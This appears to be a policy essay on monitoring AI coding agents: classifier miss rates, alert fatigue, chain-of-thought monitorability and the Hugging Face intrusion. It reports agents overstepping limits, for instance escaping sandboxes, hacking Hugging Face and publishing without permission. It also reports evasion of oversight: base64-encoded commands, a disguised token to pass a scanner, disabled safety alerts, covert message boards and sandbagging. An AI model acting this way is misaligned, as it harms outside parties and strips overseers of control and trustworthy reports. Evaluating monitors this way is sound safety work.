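| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% missed |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | Not given | 0.7% missed |
| Codex | Hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of whole runs | Not given | 3.9% of runs with no action denied |

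The 17% miss rate is probably the most informative of these figures because it is based on actions an agent attempted in real use. It is also imprecise, since about 9 misses out of 52 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused them or someone flagged them afterwards, so they exclude any harmful action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) has not asked the agent to overwrite the shared history. The engineers tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version they tried outweighed the benefits.

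Codex's lower figure (9.7%, against 17%) means little because OpenAI made up its test cases, while Anthropic collected real ones. The miss rate also depends heavily on which attacks are tested. It rose from 0.7% to 9.8% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering among the prompt injections. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that their researchers often agreed.

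Outside testers have since tried to break both products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks, so the improvement does not just reflect tuning to known examples.

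Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under auto-review. This difference is weak evidence about how the two monitors compare, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. In Codex, auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, a large effect for a monitor. According to a footnote, OpenAI has since released a newer version, which could change the result.

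BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of a stress test with 128 scenarios, reports a much higher miss rate for Claude Code. Auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 others (20%). Many of the actions never reached the classifier because fixed permissions let them through, but the miss rate was still 70% among those that should have reached it. The scenarios varied features such as how much an action could affect, so they may be harder than ordinary work. The gap between 17% and 81% suggests that a regulator should ask how a company built its test set before relying on its miss rate.

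### Ten harmful actions in a million

In the earlier bank example, a single monitor raised about 1,000 false alerts a day for 9 true ones. A second stage can remove most of the false alerts. In an invented example, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter that uses little computation catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. A second stage examines the flagged actions and keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

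| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All actions | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the filter | 8 | about 4,000 |
| Still flagged after the second stage | about 7 | about 200 |

If people had to read everything the filter flagged, they would find one harmful action in every 500 alerts. At five minutes an alert, the reading would take more than 330 hours a day. The second stage reduces this to about 17 hours, with one alert in 29 being real. But it also misses another harmful action, so about 3 of the 10 now get through.

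This calculation is safe only if the company measured the 90% and the 5% on actions that the filter had already flagged. If it tested the second stage separately, on actions of all kinds, multiplying the percentages assumes that the two stages err independently, so that a mistake by the filter does not make the same mistake by the second stage more likely.

That assumption can fail badly for false alerts. Tested alone, a second stage with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 50,000 of the million harmless actions. If its errors were independent of the filter's, it would flag 5% of the filter's 4,000 false alerts, or 200. But those 4,000 are actions that look dangerous, such as deleting a folder of temporary files, and the second stage may flag them for the same reason the filter did. In the worst case it would flag all 4,000 and save nobody any work.

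Shared errors matter less for the harmful actions in this design. A second stage that misses 1 in 10 might miss one that the filter had already missed, which leaves all 8 alerts, or one of the 8, which leaves 7. Shared errors are more dangerous where either of two layers can stop an attack alone. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the two together let through 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they miss the same attacks.

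A company can avoid the assumption by measuring the whole chain, as Anthropic did. Claude Code's first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. The two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. The second stage therefore kept about 5% of the false alerts and 89% of the true ones, close to the invented figures above. Both stages use the same model and read the same transcript, so they very likely share some errors, but the combined figures already include the effect of those shared errors.

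### Cutting the cost of checking everything

The clearest published account of how much a cheap first stage saves concerns Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which stop people from extracting dangerous information from a chatbot, for example about chemical weapons. The classifiers check text rather than an agent's commands, but they also have to examine a vast amount of harmless traffic. In the original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier screened the user's prompt and another screened the model's answer. This system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware.

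Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this use of compute in several steps, although the first step increased it. Attackers had learned to disguise dangerous answers, for instance as riddles that made sense only alongside the question. The researchers therefore switched to a single classifier that read the question and answer together. Testers found fewer ways past it, but it used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

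They then put a smaller classifier, which cost about a third as much to run, in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier checked all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. Together, the two stages cost about 43% as much as running the larger classifier on all traffic, with most of that cost coming from the first stage (33%, versus 10% for the second).

The last step replaced that first stage with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum of these to estimate whether the text is harmful. Because the model already produces these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed on 5.5% of the traffic, which reduces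 the computation from 0.43 to about 0.055, matching the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report for this step.

The finished system used 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation. If that generation added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% estimate that *Exstill* attributes to Anthropic. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the single classifier, which used more computing power than the previous generation. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Part of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, so another company that copied the two stages might see a smaller one.

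The system that uses less compute also appears to be more robust. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts to get past it, testers found one serious weakness. One reason for its robustness may be that the probe and the separate classifier make fairly different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less closely correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

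Only a company that runs the model can use a probe, because nobody else has access to the internal numbers. A bank that rents a model over the internet would have to rely on the developer's probe or pay for a separate classifier. The saving also shrinks as the first stage passes on more traffic, and it may pass on more for agents, because their harmful actions often resemble ordinary work. OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra's tool use comes with "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

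Companies can also reduce the computation or waiting time that checks add. Claude Code's second stage reuses most of the first stage's processing, because the two inputs are the same except for the final instruction. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model asynchronously, so that users do not have to wait for it. For an agent, that would mean reviewing actions after they happen instead of blocking them, and the shorter wait is not worth the risk if the action is a bank transfer.

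### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from facing many alerts, most of them false. It is Anthropic's main reason for replacing the user's approval with a model's, while OpenAI puts more weight on the frustration and lost time that constant requests cause. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, and the company therefore also commissioned an experiment.

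A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

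The decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. Programmers at work may do better than the 13.6% suggests, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

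Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work, and because a model did the grading.

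Tired or frustrated users often turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write. A monitor that interrupts too often can therefore leave users less protected than one that misses slightly more problems. For its code-review tool, OpenAI openly accepted a modest fall in the number of problems caught in return for fewer false alarms.

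Human judgement remains useful. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. People seem to pay more attention to a few decisions they can understand than to a stream of technical ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In a bank, the reviewer also needs the right expertise. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a flagged client application, where someone has to determine whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

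### More checks for riskier actions

The two coding agents already tier their monitoring by risk. They let most harmless actions through and use the reviewing model to check the rest. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to do the same across all their agents. They say companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

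The lowest tier needs the most care because the actions it allows run without any further check. For this reason, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as the one for "python", while auto mode is on. In its documentation, OpenAI advises users to allow narrow commands, such as one that only runs a project's tests.

Tiering also applies to records. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every reasoning step and tool call would cost a bank too much, and point to network security, where companies may record one data packet in every thousand. Such sampling is good for spotting trends but usually misses rare events. If 10 of a million daily actions were harmful, a log of one action in a thousand would contain a harmful one about once every hundred days. Actions that move money or change accounts need full records, even if the company samples the rest.

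The lack of a shared format for traces makes both live monitoring and later investigations harder. A bank that used both Codex and Claude Code would have to reconcile two sets of records before it could run one monitor over them. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a standard that would cover at least which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They want it to specify from the start who can see the records and how long companies keep them, because privacy protections are harder to add later. Industry-wide agreement will take time, so they advise companies to begin tiering without waiting for it.

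### A control tower for many agents

Auto-review and auto mode each check the actions of one agent, or of one agent and its helpers. An organisation with hundreds of agents also needs to know which ones are running and whether they interfere with each other. The Australian Government addresses this in an addendum to its AI technical standard, which applies to government agencies that use AI agents.

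Criterion AGT.8.1 of the addendum requires agencies to continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment. This may include checking that an agent stays within its permissions, watching for conflicts between agents, and looking for tampering with an agent's memory or tools. For example, if an agent isn't allowed to delete emails or audit logs, agencies should watch it closely to make sure it doesn't.

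Criterion AGT.8.2 says that agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central layer that monitors and manages all their agents. This is platform-level monitoring in an official document, though "should" makes it a recommendation. A control tower may include:

- real-time data on each agent's health, version and activity
- tools for tracing errors and detecting problems
- recommended or automatic responses to incidents
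- audit trails and compliance reports
- tracking of each agent's costs and choice of model

An agency could use a control tower to look across its many agents for the patterns that Chan and his co-authors wanted monitors to catch. The tower's audit trails would also give an inspector one place to start.

The criterion leaves most of the difficult choices to the agency. It sets no maximum miss rate or response time, and doesn't specify who may stop an agent or whether anyone outside the agency receives the compliance reports. Because everything on the list is optional, an agency could build little more than a dashboard of costs and running times and still call it a control tower. An agency that buys agents from several suppliers would also have to get usable traces from all of them, which is difficult without a common format.

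## OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents

Codex's auto-review checks only requests that would take an agent outside its sandbox. OpenAI runs another monitor over its employees' coding agents, which reads everything an agent sees and does in a session, as well as its chain of thought. When OpenAI described the system in March 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, and the company sent higher-severity cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

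OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with most of the remainder coming from custom or local setups. That figure applies only to coding work, not to agents in training or in tests of a model's abilities. Outside researchers later estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, but they were counting a different set of agents. OpenAI also ran other monitors over each trace, including older models, which offers some protection if a model judges a copy of itself too leniently.

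### What can happen in 30 minutes

The monitor works after the fact, reviewing a record of actions the agent has already taken. The delay has some advantages. Reviewing a whole session can show where a series of steps led, which checking a single command cannot. A false alarm also doesn't interrupt the engineer, so the company can flag more sessions than would be practical with a blocking check.

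The disadvantage is that the agent can keep working in the meantime. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take another 180 actions in half an hour, and the reviewer would still have to read the case and decide what to do. People can undo many of those actions, but they cannot reliably take back something the agent has published.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from an internal test of a later model. The agent was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest instructions said to submit them on the public site GitHub. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub.

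OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it and used its method. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The agent had published a useful training technique, so the leak did little damage. If it had published a password or customer data, deleting the post would not have contained the leak either.

### What the monitor found

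OpenAI gave four examples of misaligned behaviour that the monitor had found among its coding agents:

- encoding commands in base64, a common way of rewriting data as plain characters, to get around monitors
- calling other copies of the model to bypass restrictions
- trying to upload files to the public internet
- trying to prompt-inject the user, that is, planting instructions in its replies

The last of these came from a session in which an automated process had asked the agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually began replying with its own instructions, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. That explanation seems plausible, since deleting the keys would probably not have stopped the questions. Some readers, however, thought the agent was trying to end the conversation.

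OpenAI concluded that its models can be too eager to work around restrictions to reach the user's goal, especially when the request inadvertently encourages it. Anthropic's engineers described the same overeagerness in Claude Code. OpenAI had not detected any real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task or test). It also had not seen evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

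OpenAI found agents disguising commands from the monitor but reported no scheming, because it distinguishes the two by how far ahead the agent's goals extend. An agent that hides a command to finish today's task is evading oversight, but it need not have any aim that outlasts the session. The distinction hardly matters to a person whose files the agent uploads, but it matters more for predicting the agent's behavior, because an agent with a lasting goal might behave well for months while it waited for an opportunity.

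The lack of detected sabotage or sandbagging is weaker evidence than the four positive findings, because a monitor is most likely to miss those two behaviours. An agent that sabotages its work has a reason to make the result look like an honest mistake.

### Comparing the monitor with staff reports

OpenAI checked the monitor against cases that employees had reported independently. The monitor had flagged all of them, along with others that nobody had reported. This is a useful basic test, but a poor measure of the monitor's miss rate.

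Suppose that 100 sessions contain harmful actions. Employees report 10 of them, and the monitor flags those 10 and 40 of the others. The monitor's miss rate is 0% when measured against the employees' reports, but its true miss rate is 50%, because the remaining 50 sessions were neither reported nor flagged.

The comparison would give a fair estimate only if the reported cases were a random sample of all the harmful ones, and they almost certainly aren't. Employees report what they can see, such as a deleted folder, which is also easy for a monitor to detect. Human review does not correct the problem if reviewers mainly see sessions that the monitor has already rated as serious. That arrangement protects employees' privacy, because colleagues read less of their work, but it also means that few people read the other sessions, where the misses would be.

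One of the system's developers replied to this criticism that a model would have to think of a way to evade the monitor before it could do so. In March, OpenAI's models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, so the monitor would probably see the plan. This made the lack of adversarial testing less worrying at the time, but it also made the miss rate depend on this inability, which could change.

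OpenAI has since added other tests. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitor. Audits most directly address the weakness of staff reports, as long as the auditors also read sessions nobody flagged.

### Judging a sequence of actions

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It paused access after the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

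In one case that OpenAI describes, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer detected it. It wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

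Checking actions individually can miss this sort of behaviour because each step may look acceptable. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole sequence as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is much closer to real-time control than the March system, although the first steps in a sequence will usually have happened before the monitor can detect a pattern.

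The user's role may be a weakness. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command when it appeared among routine requests. A pause based on a whole session should be rarer and better explained, which may make people more careful. But the user also wants the task finished, and may be inclined to accept the model's account of why it broke a rule.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. These results should be read with caution because OpenAI gave no numbers and had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

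The severity ratings are debatable too. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Rating that case by its outcome makes sense for counting damage but is too generous as a measure of the monitor, because the next such command might run.

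### Paging staff and pausing the work

OpenAI extended its monitoring again in August, after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covered every use of the model with tools.

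OpenAI's two accounts of its earlier monitoring do not quite match. The August post gives internal deployments and the training runs of its most advanced models as the main priorities. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion, published later that month, says the focus was internal coding "rather than research workloads". In both, OpenAI acknowledges gaps in its monitoring, which a high coverage figure for coding agents could not have revealed.

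The expanded system works in stages, like the filters in the previous section. Activation probes, which read the model's internal numbers, run on every token it produces. Suspicious cases go to a model that reviews the reasoning and tool use, then to an investigating agent that can read the full transcript. OpenAI's October description includes another layer of automated investigation before humans respond.

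OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. That is far more than the roughly 1% that Anthropic's classifiers add for a chatbot. The difference makes sense because an investigator may have to read hours of an agent's work to understand a single alert.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The table compares this rule with the two earlier systems.

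| | Coding agents, March | Long-running model, July | Training and evaluations, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges the alert | A human reviewer | The user | Safety, security and research staff |
| What the agent can do in the meantime | Continue | Nothing, if the monitor has paused the session | Continue for up to 30 minutes after the page, unless staff stop it sooner |

Staff who see an ambiguous alert often wait for more evidence, and under the August rule, waiting leads to a pause. However, if both steps take the full time allowed, an agent could keep working for an hour after the monitor first flagged the problem. The rule also relies on people to carry it out, and in August OpenAI was still working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

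There is some evidence that the system can work faster than its targets. In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July intrusion, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when they had breached Hugging Face.

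The September case is the better evidence because the monitor faced an event OpenAI had not already studied. But it is a single success, which is little evidence of how often the monitor misses such events. The replay supports the narrower claim that the new system would have detected this particular intrusion. It cannot establish that the staff who received the alert would have stopped the agents.

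### Why chains of thought are useful

Monitors read a model's reasoning mainly because it often reveals the purpose of an action. A command to copy a file may be part of a backup or a theft, and the chain of thought may show which. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read chains of thought were more effective in practical settings than those that read only actions. It also found that most of the leading models it compared were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

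*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorability as whether a monitor can predict something of interest about an agent's behaviour from what it can observe, such as the chain of thought. Prediction can fail because the reasoning omits the relevant information or because the monitor cannot interpret it. The reasoning need not include every step. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can supply that step can still follow the calculation.

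Training can damage monitorability. If a company penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI therefore tries to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought. The company has nevertheless graded some by accident. It found no clear loss of monitorability as a result, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

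Researchers have known about this fragility for some time. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect how easily chains of thought could be monitored. The outlook seemed fairly good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little ability to control their written reasoning.

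### Why they may become less reliable

Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. As mentioned earlier, the model evaded internal monitors; it did so on sabotage tasks, and it could also deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial".

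These results mostly concern what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor. They do not establish that it does so unprompted, and in OpenAI's other tests it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages within ordinary-looking reasoning. It infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model still has to write out its thinking to solve harder ones. That is only some comfort, because a harmful action can be as simple as deleting a database with one command.

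Measurements of monitorability can also mislead. In one type of test, researchers run the same problem many times with and without a change, such as a hint towards a wrong answer. The effect of the change is

effect = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is how often the behaviour occurs with the change and p₀ is how often it occurs without it. If the model gives a wrong answer in 18 of 30 runs with the hint and 3 of 30 without it, the effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the monitor has something real to detect. If the counts are 4 and 3, the difference may be chance, and it makes little sense to blame the monitor for missing it.

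Guan and colleagues found that an apparent drop in monitorability during one training run was largely noise of this kind. They now use some of the runs to choose which problems to count and the rest to measure the monitor. The fall in Astra's monitorability is unlikely to be just statistical noise, because they published this correction in April, well before the Astra results, and Astra's greater control over its reasoning is separate evidence of a decline.

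Newer work suggests that the trend will continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study published in November, measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain architectural changes, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

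Astra uses "looped" transformers, a variant of the standard design for language models. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. One developer's restraint would have limited value if its competitors gained an advantage from less readable models.

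OpenAI's monitors read tool calls and internal activity as well as chains of thought, and the company says the Astra results underline the need for other ways to audit a model's alignment. But the news site Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said monitorability has "no good substitute now". These positions can both be right, because an internal probe may detect that something is wrong without showing what the agent is trying to do, and a human reviewer with 30 minutes to decide needs to know that.

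Agents can also interfere with a monitor directly. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that nobody outside the company was affected, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation yet. The company is assessing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring more broadly. Even a monitor that interprets an agent's chain of thought perfectly is of little use if the agent can turn off its alerts, so coding agents should not have permission to change the systems that monitor them.

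## The Hugging Face intrusion: alerts raised and not acted on

Even when a monitor's alerts work, people still have to act on them. OpenAI staff noticed related misbehaviour three times in the seven weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The work continued after the first two times. After the third, OpenAI paused it for a two-day repair and then restarted it.

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August, which is the company's account of its own mistakes. Independent researchers investigated what the agents did but not how the staff responded.

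### A hacking test with reduced safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part. OpenAI ran both without auto-review, its products' system prompts (standing instructions to the model), or the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in those products. The company wanted to measure the models' full ability, and filters that blocked hacking would have distorted the result.

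The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often customers' agents misbehave or how well the checks on them work. A bank would not instruct its account-opening agent to break into software, and the agent's actions would normally have to pass several checks that OpenAI had removed here.

But the reason for removing the filters does not apply to monitoring. A filter changes a test result by stopping the agent, whereas a monitor that only reads the trace does not affect it. OpenAI could have measured the models' full ability while watching them more closely than usual. Instead, models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, according to a journalist quoted in Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.

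OpenAI's ordinary security tools covered the research network and raised alerts. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance therefore slightly overstates the problem in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, where he similarly describes a sandbox with a hole and a system that seemed to have no monitoring.

### Three warnings

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What OpenAI did |
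| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around May 26 | Agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet | An internal team | No pause reported |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents probing the research network | Incident responders and on-call staff | Let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a server | Responders, but their leaders did not know about the message board | Repaired the server and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
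| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party | Staff who read the announcement | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Incident responders | Began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Responders connected their investigation with Hugging Face's | Responders, then executives | Told Hugging Face, and the public the next day |

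The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a server for downloading software packages. In May, agents in training began leaving notes on it for one another, at first to ask for files they needed for their tasks but could not get. By May 26 some had used the same server to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the forbidden access. OpenAI does not identify the team, or say whether the team told the incident responders or had the authority to stop the training.

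The agents were still learning in May, so stopping the problem then might have kept them from making a habit of getting around their restrictions, as well as preventing a leak. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, and that the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run. The research model behind most of the July intrusion had trained while the message board and the internet access were available.

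The clearest failure to escalate followed the June 27 alert. The monitor detected real misconduct, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator access to the server a day earlier, but the responders seem not to have discovered this until July.

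OpenAI does not explain this advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Staff probably considered the alert explained once they knew where it came from, because network probing looks normal during a hacking test. But ExploitGym gives each agent a target, and the shared server was not one, so tracing the alert to a test did not show that the activity was harmless.

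A responder in this position can compare the cost of stopping with the expected cost of continuing. It makes sense to stop when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the activity leads to serious harm, H is the cost of that harm and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose, with invented figures, that pausing an evaluation costs $50,000 and a break-in at another company would cost $10 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if the probability of a break-in is above 0.5%. Staff cannot halt a test for every raw alert, but by June 27 they had investigated this one and confirmed that agents were outside their limits.

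The people making such decisions may have thought they had a lot to lose by stopping. *The New York Times* reported in September that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring during tests, according to an extract in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees spoke anonymously, though the newspaper saw the messages. Their warning concerned monitoring in general, so it does not show that anyone pressed the on-call staff to keep this run going.

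The July 5 warning was partly luck. The agents had used the package server so heavily that it failed late the previous evening, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account while dealing with the outage. They took the server offline that day, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses they had found and reported one to the software's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

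This was a competent repair of the server, but it did not address why agents kept attacking it. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents might have asked why, but OpenAI says they did not yet know that the message board existed or appreciate how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI's own responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

The company now plans to define who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests this was not clear enough before. It also accepts that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) traces those signals to late May.

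### Six days without an alert

The rebuilt server contained the agents for less than two days. Early on July 8 they reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to get out, but the agent found a way around them. OpenAI does not report that the block alerted anyone. Claude Code, by comparison, brings in the user after three blocked actions in a row, and a blocked attempt to leave a sealed test environment deserves at least as much attention.

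The break-in began on July 11. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A reviewer who checked the traces each morning would have seen the intrusion only after it was largely complete.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, cut off access on July 13 and announced the incident three days later without knowing who was responsible. On July 17 OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attacker had taken any of its data. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack ended.

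OpenAI discovered the connection while investigating the July 19 alert about agents attacking its own systems. Responders found login credentials for Hugging Face among the files the agents had left behind, and they warned Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, during which it also found the address of OpenAI's package server. Neither company could have worked out the full story from its own records. If the agents' traffic had carried an identifier like the one Chan and his co-authors proposed, Hugging Face might have known whom to call on July 11, although agents that steal credentials may also remove identifiers.

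### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board.

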